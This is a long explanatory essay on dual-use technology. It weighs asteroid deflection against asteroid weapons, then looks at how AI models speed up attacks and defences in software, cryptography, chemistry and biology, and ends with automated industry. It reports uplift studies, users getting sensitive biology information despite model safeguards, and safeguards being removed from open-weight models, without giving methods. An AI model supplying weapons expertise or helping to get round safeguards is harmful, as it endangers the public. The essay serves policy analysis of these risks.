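The biggest simplification is in the energy of the push. To push an asteroid one way, something else has to carry the same momentum (mass times velocity) the other way. A hydrogen-oxygen rocket engine fixed to this asteroid would have to burn about 127 tonnes of propellant. Its exhaust would carry more than a quarter of a kiloton of energy, about 220,000 times the ideal figure, before counting the fuel needed to get the engine there. The impact would still release more than 4 million times the exhaust's energy.

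A 300-metre asteroid could devastate a region but probably would not threaten human survival. Sagan and Ostro put the threshold for a global catastrophe at a diameter of about 1.5 kilometres. They estimated that an asteroid of that size would release 100,000 megatons, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. It would have 125 times the mass of the 300-metre asteroid, so changing its speed by the same amount would take 125 times the propellant.

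### What DART achieved

NASA tested deflection on 26 September 2022 with a 580-kilogram spacecraft called DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test). It hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The impact speed was 6.1 kilometres per second, which gave the collision the energy of about 2.6 tonnes of TNT.

Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, found that the DART spacecraft's impact shortened the asteroid's 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes. If the spacecraft had just stuck to the asteroid, the orbit should have become about 7 minutes shorter. The extra push came from debris that flew off the surface and drove the asteroid the other way, much as exhaust drives a rocket. Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*,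 calculated that the asteroid's speed along its orbit changed by 2.7 millimetres per second. They estimated the total push at 2.2 to 4.9 times the spacecraft's momentum, a wide range because nobody knew Dimorphos's mass.

Later measurements favour the lower end of the range for the multiplier. Makadia and colleagues, in *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection* (2026), estimate that Dimorphos is about one and a half times as dense as water, close to the lowest density that Cheng and colleagues considered. With a multiplier of 2.2, changing the 300-metre asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres per second would take about 70 spacecraft like DART. About 25 might be enough if they all struck along its direction of travel and the threefold drift had time to build up.

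The impact also slowed both asteroids in their shared orbit around the sun by 11.7 micrometres per second. According to NASA, this was the first time people had measurably changed the solar orbit of a natural object. By the straight-line calculation, the pair would be less than 4 kilometres out of place after ten years. NASA also says that DART could not have put Didymos on course for the earth. An agency can therefore test deflection safely if it chooses the right target.

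The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached the two asteroids in November 2026 to inspect the result. According to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026), the crater is almost as wide as Dimorphos. Dimorphos used to keep one face towards Didymos but now tumbles chaotically, and hundreds of boulders are moving around the pair. The deflection was larger than models had predicted. A stronger push than expected does no harm when the goal is only to make an asteroid miss the earth, but it would ruin an attempt to make one hit.

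### From the "planetoid bomb" to *Dark Skies*

People thought of asteroids as weapons decades before anyone could move one. In January 1962, the aerospace engineer Dandridge Cole warned that the Soviet Union might be able to steer an asteroid into a target on Earth as early as 1970. Two years later, Cole and Donald Cox published *Islands in Space*, which proposed that a government capture an asteroid 2 to 8 kilometres wide and keep it as a deterrent. The political scientist Daniel Deudney describes their scheme in Open Forum's *Planet wars*. Cole and Cox expected the impact to destroy whole countries but thought it would be less terrible than a general nuclear war, because it would produce no fallout. They argued that an enemy would not fear a surprise attack, because bringing the asteroid down would take at least several hours, but could not stop it even with several days' warning.

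Cole and Cox also thought that an attacker might escape retaliation because the impact would look like a natural disaster. This conflicts with using the asteroid as a deterrent, which works only if the enemy knows who controls it. Nobody would mistake an asteroid that a government had parked near the earth for a natural one.

By the 1990s, the debate was about protecting the Earth from natural impacts. Some scientists and weapons laboratories wanted to develop methods in advance for deflecting asteroids, mostly with nuclear explosions. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague Steven Ostro supported a telescope survey, costing about $300 million, to find dangerous asteroids. They opposed building deflection systems before anyone had found an asteroid on a collision course.

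A natural impact big enough to wreck civilization happens once every few hundred thousand years, so the chance in any one century is about one in a few thousand. Sagan and Ostro thought the chance of somebody misusing deflection technology was unknown but probably much higher. They pointed out that "madmen" sometimes come to power in modern states. In 1945, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany, including what its people needed to survive, and threats of retaliation would probably not have stopped him from using such a weapon.

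They also tried to show that misuse was feasible. With colleagues, they calculated that nuclear explosions with a total yield of about 60 megatons could steer an asteroid called 1991 OA into the earth in 2070. About a hundred large asteroids were then known to cross the earth's orbit, and only about one a century would come close enough for this. But they believed there were about 2,000 in all, which would mean an opportunity roughly every five years once astronomers had found them. The survey that would warn of natural impacts would also provide a list of possible weapons. By 2002 astronomers had cut the estimate to about 900, which by the same reasoning would mean an opportunity every eleven years.

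Sagan and Ostro thought waiting would do little harm because a survey would probably give decades of warning. This holds for asteroids but not for comets from the outer solar system, which might be visible for only a few months before impact. They accepted that comets could account for up to a quarter of the serious danger, but thought that civilization could not afford a defense against them and that such a defense would create even less acceptable risks.

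The comparison between misuse and natural impacts depends on the probability of misuse, which nobody can measure. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of misuse per century would exceed the natural risk. But for misuse to happen, someone would have to want a global catastrophe, have a space programme, find a suitable asteroid, steer it accurately and go years without being stopped. Sagan and Ostro had good evidence that some people want such a catastrophe, but much less evidence that any of them could do the rest.

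In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney extended the argument further into the future. He expects people who settle other worlds to grow apart from those on Earth. *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* explains that distance would make it impossible to govern the settlements together, and that surviving in such different environments would require biological as well as technological changes. The resulting differences in values and bodies would contribute to conflict. The settlers would also already be moving asteroids to mine them.

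The earth's gravity would put it at a disadvantage in such a conflict. Escaping from its surface takes about five times as much energy per kilogram as escaping from Mars, and anything that falls to the earth from far away arrives at 11 kilometres per second or more. Mars is also closer to the main asteroid belt, and a government there would not suffer the climate effects of an impact on the earth. Deudney therefore considers fears of asteroid bombardment "more plausible after successful colonization than among Earth-bound states".

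Bleddyn Bowen, an academic who studies space warfare, disagrees with parts of the book but thinks that space enthusiasts should take its arguments seriously. A critic in The Space Review objects that Deudney applies to space theories of geopolitics developed for the surface of the earth. France and Germany always share a border, while the distance between the earth and Mars varies from about 55 million to 401 million kilometres. Founders Pledge, an organization that advises donors, doubts that Martians would see the whole earth as one enemy, since they might have allies there or want to conquer parts of it intact.

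Shortly before DART's impact, Deudney wrote that diverting asteroids towards the earth takes essentially the same technology as diverting them away from it. If the test succeeded, he argued, humanity would have demonstrated a destructive capability far greater than that of nuclear weapons. The test did succeed, but it showed only that a spacecraft can hit a small asteroid and change its speed by an amount that nobody could predict accurately.

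### The case against asteroid weapons

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* replies to Sagan and Deudney, arguing mainly that an asteroid can miss the earth in countless ways, while an attacker has to hit one small target. Protecting the earth may therefore take much simpler equipment than attacking it.

Steering an asteroid into the earth takes much more precision than steering one away. Suppose an asteroid will pass the earth at the distance of the moon, which is about 60 earth radii. To make it hit the earth, an attacker with ten years to go must change its speed by 1.2 metres per second, and an error of more than about 2 per cent will make it miss. A defender who wants to turn a direct hit into a miss can aim to move the asteroid by two earth radii, and will still succeed if the push is only a little over half as strong as planned. Sagan and Ostro warned that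 a sudden change of more than about 1 metre per second would break up an asteroid, so the attacker would also have to use several smaller pushes and track the result of each.

Hitting a particular country is harder still. *Space Weapons, Earth Wars*, a 2002 study by Robert Preston and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimates that a 1 per cent error in the push could move the point of impact by about 1,000 kilometres. To damage a chosen large target, an attacker would have to control the push to one part in 10,000. A collision like DART's is too imprecise for this, because the multiplier could have been anything from 2.2 to 4.9.

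Preston and colleagues therefore considered a machine that would sit on the asteroid and throw pieces of its rock into space. They found that the machine would have to throw several tens of tonnes of rock to redirect, in less than a month, an asteroid that would explode with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb. That would take tens of thousands of shots, and one bad shot could noticeably spoil the aim.

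An attacker would also have to wait for a suitable asteroid. Preston and colleagues thought that one with the force of a nuclear weapon might come within reach every month or two, because asteroids pass within the moon's distance about 3,600 times as often as they hit the earth. The attack would then take at least several months. In that time, the enemy could win the war, or the attacker's own government could change its mind. As Founders Pledge points out, the political dispute might also end before the asteroid arrived. The largest asteroids would be no better as threats, because few people would believe that a government would risk a mass extinction that could include its own people.

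The delay gives other countries a chance to notice and respond. Sagan and Ostro conceded that many countries would be watching an asteroid like 1991 OA, but asked who would pay to look for nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away. An attacker might hide the explosions behind the asteroid. The new orbit would be harder to hide, since anyone who kept tracking the asteroid could work out where it was going.

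A defender who learned of the attack early could then deflect the asteroid again, as Founders Pledge argues. But the table shows that a defender with one year's notice must change the asteroid's velocity ten times as much as one with ten years' notice, and that with a day to go, deflecting a large asteroid is hopeless. Making an asteroid miss the earth is easier than making it hit only if both sides have similar amounts of time. The defender also needs a spacecraft ready to launch. Sagan and Ostro were alarmed by the idea of keeping a fleet on permanent standby, because whoever controlled it could misuse it.

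Cost is probably the strongest objection for now. Preston and colleagues estimated that the infrastructure for asteroid weapons would cost at least ten times as much as developing and producing nuclear weapons. A government that could afford it could instead build a nuclear arsenal, which would be ready to use within minutes and could be aimed at a single city. They concluded that asteroid weapons would probably remain "safely in the realm of science fiction".

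The kind of person Sagan and Ostro feared might not care about precision or speed. Founders Pledge argues that someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would find contagious biological weapons far cheaper. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had no realistic way to move an asteroid but could make nerve agent. A large asteroid would suit such a person better in one way, since its effects would depend much less on luck than those of a disease. But steering one would require many skilled people to cooperate for several years, and most of them would presumably want to live.

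Founders Pledge also considers whether a cult could sabotage a mission to deflect an asteroid already heading for Earth. The cult would then not need to aim an asteroid itself. Such an opportunity would be extremely rare, though, and governments could protect the mission's computers if one arose.

### When many groups move asteroids

Most of these objections assume that an attacker has to build all the equipment specifically for the attack, but mining companies might one day build much of it. Preston and colleagues noted that asteroid weapons need much the same equipment as mining the moon or building solar power stations in space, and that a weapons project could hide inside a civil programme. The attacker would then pay only for the extra steps. Small drones became cheap weapons in the same way, after civilian customers had paid for the factories.

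Mining could also shorten the wait. Companies would want to bring asteroids close to their customers, and in the 1990s some people proposed putting them into orbit around the earth to extract platinum and similar metals. Suppose a company's tug is bringing our 300-metre asteroid past the earth, three earth radii from its centre. A month before arrival, changing the asteroid's velocity by about 5 metres per second would be enough to make it hit the earth. A tug that could bring the asteroid there would probably have changed its velocity by far more than that. The crew would also have tracked the asteroid precisely for years, which is most of what an attacker needs to aim it.

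An unusual manoeuvre would attract less attention if hundreds of asteroids were changing course each year for commercial reasons. Observers could still calculate where each one was heading, but a hostile change might come only weeks before impact, when deflecting the asteroid would take a large push. Commercial traffic could also put an asteroid on course for the earth by accident, through a failed engine or a navigation error. The arguments about cheaper weapons do not apply to accidents.

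Founders Pledge accepts that the risk may rise if people spread through the solar system, though it still considers asteroid weapons unlikely. It expects that a society with enough energy to settle other planets would prefer faster and more precise weapons, such as powerful beams. This is a good reason to doubt that asteroids would become the main weapon in a war between planets, but beams that could replace them as weapons of mass destruction would be at least as dangerous and would leave no time to respond.

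Deudney wants to forbid any single government or company from altering an asteroid's orbit, and give the job to a consortium of leading states, staffed by members of their armed forces. Founders Pledge does not recommend that donors specifically fund work on asteroid weapons, but it suggests some rules for anyone who wants to. One would set a minimum distance from the earth for asteroids that companies move for mining. If the minimum were the distance to the moon, an attacker would have to change an asteroid's speed by about 150 metres per second a month before impact, instead of 5.

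## AI models: how one skill serves both attack and defence

A company that uses an AI model to look for weaknesses in its own website can use it on someone else's by typing a different instruction. Unless the model's safeguards block the request, this takes a few seconds, whereas an American car factory needed about 23 months to switch to making aircraft engines.

That is the conversion time for the model alone. A weapon made with its help may still need materials, a laboratory or a way into the victim's computers. Much of the disagreement about AI and weapons is over how hard these are to get.

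### Training once, copying for almost nothing

The most important models here are large language models (LLMs). A developer trains an LLM to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, then trains it further to answer questions, write programs and carry out long tasks. An LLM holds knowledge, as a textbook does, but it is more useful because it can apply that knowledge to a user's own problem, suggest why an attempt failed and do most of the work of writing software.

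An AI model supplies expertise, much as a steel mill supplies metal and an enrichment plant supplies fissile material. Expertise is scarce because people need years to acquire it. Someone who wants a chemist's help with a poison also has to find one who will agree and won't call the police, whereas a model refuses only if its developer has managed to make it refuse. Enriched uranium is no use to a hacker, but the same model can help in many fields, including programming, chemistry and virology.

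Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in 2024, shows how much more it costs to train a model than to run it. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, while writing takes about two:

training = 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 38 million billion billion calculations

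writing one token = 2 × 405 billion = 810 billion calculations

Training therefore took as much computation as writing 47 trillion tokens, about 4.7 billion times as much as writing an answer of 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that training cost about $170 million. At the same price per calculation, the answer would cost less than four cents, close to what hosting companies charged for one of that length.

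Copying the model costs even less. Its parameters fill about 810 gigabytes, which a fast home connection can download in two hours, and whoever downloads them gets the benefit of its training. Ukrainian drone makers similarly benefited from factories that Chinese companies had built to supply hobbyists, though they had to pay for every motor. Running the full model takes a server with several expensive chips, but people can rent such a server by the hour. Difficult tasks cost far more than a single answer, because a model may have to work for days or make thousands of attempts.

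### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI has changed conversion time most clearly in computer security. In 2026, researchers using AI models found two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws could let a stranger run programs on someone else's server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the case back to 2024, when the security firm Quarkslab carried out the first outside audit of PHP in years. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab had reported, a PHP developer saw signs that the language could corrupt its own memory when it ran out of space. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit this, but found no way to do it. Every fix the team considered had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing many other developers to change theirs. Because the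 team also worked by consensus, the fix stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began a new audit with funding from OpenAI and help from its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported a working attack based on the same memory problem. OpenAI staff independently reported the cause the same day. On 24 August, the Google-owned security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it.

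Developers had therefore known about the problem for about two years without finding a way to exploit it, while researchers using AI models found one in twelve days. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports Calif's view that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model, and that no model could yet find every bug from simple prompts. But Calif also said that it had used only generally available models and no special tools, so a skilled attacker could have done the same. Wiz also used GPT-5.6 Sol, along with other models. When several teams can get the same expertise from AI models, they are more likely to find the same flaw within days of each other, and some of those teams may be criminals.

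Repairing the flaws took much longer than finding them. The foundation made the repair its top priority on 11 August, and its developers eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The PHP project released the patches on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. Calif had found the attack in about a sixth of that time. AI had also added to the developers' workload. Since the start of July, the security team had published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI models helped sort the reports, but a person made every decision and worked on every patch.

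The biggest web hosts received the patches in confidence before the public release. The plan worked until 20 October, two days before the intended release date, when the official reference numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online. Many defenders feared that attackers with AI models would work out the details and strike before the patches were ready. The British and European Union cybersecurity agencies advised organizations to take systems offline, and many websites became unavailable.

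The mass break-ins that many people expected did not happen. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, says this was because the confidential preparation mostly worked and the flaws were hard to exploit. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the release. Those attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and broke into a network connected to the US government, though this rests on a single trade publication.

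Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security profession overreacted. The lack of a disaster is only weak evidence that it did, because the early patches and shutdowns may have prevented one. The danger also continued after October. Many servers remained unpatched, and on 19 November Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported patches for seven more critical vulnerabilities. One of these completed an October patch that had not fully worked.

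On balance, defenders gained more from AI in this case. They found the flaws early enough to protect the largest hosts, and OpenAI, which sells the models, described the episode as a "Defender's Window". Each repair also removes a flaw permanently, although developers add new flaws as they write new code. But AI shortened the search for flaws far more than it shortened the work of testing a repair and persuading millions of people to install it. Sandle (2026) likewise argues in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity's new AI paradox* that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. Defenders will therefore gain most where software has well-funded maintainers and updates automatically, while attackers will gain most from neglected software, such as a factory controller program that nobody has updated for ten years.

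### Weaknesses in cryptography

A flaw in the mathematics behind encryption is harder to deal with than a flaw in a program, which developers can repair by changing the code. Much of the internet's security depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knows, impractically hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two very large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering the primes from the answer could take longer than the age of the universe. Nobody has proved that a much faster method doesn't exist. Anyone who finds one may be able to read other people's messages or forge their signatures without building anything except perhaps a large computer.

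On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. They did not name any algorithm, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are.

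Official warnings three days earlier were mixed. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), jointly said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both statements could be true, because a weakness that takes enormous effort to exploit might endanger military secrets without putting bank accounts at immediate risk.

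Defenders already have a replacement. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect these standards, and both now plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. However, the new standards also depend on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. Most of the standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If AI can find weaknesses in the old mathematics, it might one day find weaknesses in these standards too.

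Switching also does not protect messages that somebody has already intercepted, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic and decrypt it once a method becomes available. A government that secretly discovered the same weaknesses would therefore gain more by staying silent and reading its rivals' old messages than by helping everyone fix the weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could too, and the companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. They argue that testing models for these abilities before release gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

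In cryptography, whoever makes a discovery first therefore has an advantage for as long as others keep using the old system. After they switch, the discovery is useful only against old records and any organizations still using the old system.

### Toxic molecules on a computer

Before LLMs were in wide use, drug researchers showed how easily an AI model's purpose can change. Urbina and colleagues (2022) made a small change to a model that could only design molecules and predict their effects, and it then listed thousands of probably lethal molecules. They had built the model largely from public data and open software, so other people with similar training could have made something like it.

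The researchers made none of the molecules on their list. To turn such a prediction into a weapon, an attacker would have to find out whether the molecule can be made, obtain ingredients that suppliers and governments watch, produce enough of it without being poisoned, and get it to the victims. Most predicted molecules would probably fail at one of these stages. A longer list of poisons also adds little to what an attacker can do, because governments have known of extremely lethal ones for decades.

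Inspectors and customs officers who work from lists of named chemicals could miss new molecules. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this by banning any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. For now, AI probably helps medicine more than it helps poisoners, because drug companies have the laboratories and staff to test thousands of predictions and small criminal groups do not. A government with a secret weapons programme would also have these resources, so it could gain more from AI than a criminal group could.

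### What controlled studies have found about uplift

*Uplift* is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a tool such as an AI model. Researchers can measure it only by comparing how people do with and without the tool, because someone who succeeds with a model might have done just as well with a search engine. Most recent studies of uplift concern biology, where a successful attack could spread far beyond its first victims.

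AI models can help beginners a great deal with biology work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who could use AI models with beginners who had only the internet. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months. Another 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program, and each typically completed one long task. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The models often scored higher on their own than when beginners used them, which suggests that the participants did not make full use of them. About nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information, despite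 the models' safeguards.

Companies have found similar results in tests of planning. In 2025 Anthropic asked small groups to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored an average of 25 per cent, while those using Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards scored 63 per cent. The plans still had critical failures, but Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out a serious risk and released the model with stronger protections.

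A good plan does not guarantee a working experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest trial so far of beginners doing complex biology in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. The main test was whether they could complete three successive tasks resembling part of virologists' work. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did five of the 76 without it.

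So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. On one routine task, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a gap that could be due to chance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get through more of the steps before they failed.

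Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skills that people learn by watching and practising, such as keeping equipment sterile or recognizing healthy cells through a microscope. A video can show these skills better than written advice can. The computer-based tests mostly measured what people could find out and reason through, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

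The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. Developers have since released much stronger ones, so the trial is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with today's models. Better reasoning alone won't improve a beginner's manual skill, but a model that watches through a camera might notice mistakes that a text-based model cannot.

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026. It notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological or chemical weapons. But the experts found it hard to judge how much material barriers still held people back. An attacker has to obtain restricted materials, produce enough of the weapon, keep it effective and deliver it. Researchers can't run a realistic trial of all this without making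 a weapon.

### The argument that AI will make weapons cheap

Some people expect AI to enable many more groups to acquire weapons of mass destruction. They argue that companies train models in biology, chemistry and programming because customers will pay for those skills, and that weapons research needs many of the same skills. For example, a model that finds a cheaper way to make an industrial chemical may also find a cheaper way to make a poison. Ordinary competition could therefore improve models' weapons expertise even if no developer intends it.

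Such models can spread even if nobody releases one. As engineers make training more efficient, it gets cheaper to reach any given level of ability, and groups that could never have afforded to train today's best models eventually can train equally capable ones. Cryptography spread in this way. Governments once controlled it as a military technology, but cheap computers later made it widely available.

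How far this lowers the price of a weapon depends on what share of the cost goes on expertise:

new cost = old cost × (1 − share spent on expertise)

If AI supplied expertise free, a weapon would become ten times cheaper if expertise made up 90 per cent of its cost, but only a tenth cheaper if it made up 10 per cent. About 83 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs. If AI had done all of Los Alamos's work free, the project would have cost about 4 per cent less. This calculation leaves out the expertise of the engineers who designed the production plants, but a country that got their designs free would still have to build the plants.

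The argument is much stronger for biological weapons, because the equipment and materials cost far less. Supporters point to the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose well-funded attempts at biological weapons failed partly because its members misunderstood what they were growing. A good adviser might have corrected them. Some supporters also claim that expert help would have made the cult's weapons many orders of magnitude deadlier, but this is much harder to show. The cult also struggled with production and delivery, which require practical skill as well as correct information. If robots come to do more laboratory work, a lack of practical skill will be less of an obstacle.

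Trials with beginners may also study the wrong people. A beginner lacks almost everything an attack requires, so advice alone may not be enough. A government laboratory or a rogue virologist already has the equipment and practical skill, and may lack only the solution to a hard design problem. The National Academies ranked new pathogens as a low concern in 2018 because of such problems, and AI is well suited to solving them. Few people have the skills to use such help, but each of them could do far more harm than a beginner.

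The skills that AI companies sell carry over to weapons research, and the studies on computer-based tasks are good evidence of this. The claim that weapons will therefore become cheap holds for attacks on software, where expertise is almost the whole cost. It is plausible but unproven for biology, and mostly wrong for nuclear weapons as long as making fissile material takes a large plant. The claim also covers only people who misuse models that obey them. An AI system that escaped human control would raise different problems.

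### Why the balance differs between fields

AI speeds up thinking for both attackers and defenders, so the balance between them depends largely on the other work each has to do.

| Field | What AI speeds up | What still slows attackers | What still slows defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finding flaws, writing attacks and repairs | Very little once an attack works | Testing repairs and getting people to install them |
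| Encryption | Finding weaknesses in the mathematics | Intercepting messages, perhaps computing power | Replacing the old system everywhere |
| Chemical weapons | Predicting which molecules are toxic | Materials, production and delivery | Identifying the poison and reaching victims in time |
| Biological weapons | Design, planning and solving problems | Materials, laboratory skill, production and delivery | Clinical trials, manufacture and distribution |

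Defenders can deploy a software patch much faster than a vaccine. Once developers have tested a patch, they can send it to every connected computer in the world for almost nothing. In January 2020, the American company Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorized it eleven months later, after the company had tested it in a trial of about 30,000 people and increased production. An AI model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days. Models might also shorten trials, for example by helping researchers choose the best candidates, but they can't make volunteers develop immunity any faster.

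In biology, defenders gain little from faster design once a disease is spreading, so their best chance is to stop the attack beforehand. It helps that an attacker has to buy physical materials, because suppliers can check who is buying. In software, an attacker needs little more than a computer and may leave no trace before striking, but defenders can recover much faster and the damage rarely kills anyone directly. AI may therefore make successful cyberattacks more common long before it makes successful biological attacks common, while biological attacks remain the greater danger to human survival.

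### Open-weight models

Llama 3.1 is an *open-weight model*, which means anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. When a company keeps a model on its own computers, it can look for signs of misuse, ban users and fix a weak safeguard for everyone at once. It can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's machine, and people have repeatedly removed the safeguards on open-weight models.

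Defenders benefit from open-weight models too. A hospital can use one to check its software without sending confidential code to an outside company, and volunteers who maintain free software can afford to run one. Outside researchers can also examine how the model works. These benefits are largest in software, where defenders can act quickly on what they learn. The risks are probably largest in biology, where defenders can't respond quickly.

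The International AI Safety Report estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, defenders with early access to a new ability have at most about a year before attackers can use it unsupervised, and less if attackers get past the safeguards on closed models. PHP's developers needed 71 days to repair their software, and Moderna needed slightly less than a year to get its vaccine authorized. Governments expected to need much longer to replace the internet's cryptography, and in 2022 the United States set itself a target of 2035.

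## Automated industry: how AI could enlarge the capacity that can be converted

Most of the cost of a nuclear weapon goes on plants that make fissile material, so free expertise would barely lower it, but cheap plants would lower it much more. Some researchers think AI will eventually make these plants cheap by controlling robots that can do everything factory workers do. The robots could then build factories that make more robots, and a country's output might double every year or faster. The country would have far more civilian industry to convert to weapons production, and converting it would take less time.

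In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect an industrial explosion to follow an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems. Software would come first because a company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it has trained it, while factories would need years to make millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

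### Three stages

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It monitors them through cameras and microphones they wear, advises each of them, and coordinates whole projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the output of individual workers, triple the output of firms through better organization, and double the number of manual workers as office staff lose their jobs to AI. Multiplied together and rounded down, these effects would give a one-time gain of about tenfold.

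The estimate looks high. The best firms owe part of their lead to better workers and better machines, so the first two gains overlap. Doubling the number of workers would also require more workspace. If a press already runs at full speed, giving its operator better advice won't produce more car doors, and ten times the output would take roughly ten times the metal.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and growth begins to drive further growth. A network of factories would make the robots' parts, the machines that make the parts, and the machines that make those machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. In the third stage, manufacturers build with machines of roughly atomic size, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. This stage is the most speculative, and industry could grow enormously without it.

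### How long a doubling would take

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it. One starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). They think AI managers could get two to four times as much out of the same equipment, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

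The other estimate starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as a highly productive person, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But new factories take a year or two to build, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it because they assume AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

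Both calculations are biased towards fast growth. The first includes the value added by businesses such as bakeries and drug companies, which don't make machinery, and it leaves nothing for people to consume. The second uses a wage that would probably fall if millions of robots competed for the same jobs. The note's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix concludes with "a few years", which seems the safer estimate.

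Actual robot numbers are growing much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and nearly 4.7 million in use, 9 per cent more in use than a year earlier. At that rate, the stock doubles in eight years. Most of these robots are arms fixed to a factory floor. By Davidson and Hadshar's count, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total as of May 2025. Even if that number doubled every year, it would take ten years to pass 100 million. Converting car factories to make robots could speed up growth in the early years.

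Growth might also accelerate, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. Across the whole economy, costs halve with about every three doublings of production. Suppose robots follow that pattern, and halving their cost also halves the time their number takes to double. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. After five and a quarter years, there would be 512 times as many robots as at the start. If the pattern continued, their number would become infinite after six years, so the pattern has to end before then.

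Energy may limit how far automated industry can grow. Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots could use 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the earth, or about 10,000 terawatts. The world now uses about 19 terawatts, so its total energy use could double only nine times before reaching that level. They suggest that the fastest possible doubling time is days or weeks, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These animals show that complicated things can multiply quickly, but unlike robots, they don't need chip factories. Extending the most favourable cost trend gives a doubling time of less than a second, which suggests that such trends cannot continue that far.

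### Two rivals with different doubling times

Small differences in doubling time soon become large differences in output. Take two countries that each start with an output of 100 units a year. The faster one doubles its output every year and the slower one every two years:

faster country after six years = 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400

slower country after six years = 100 × 2³ = 800

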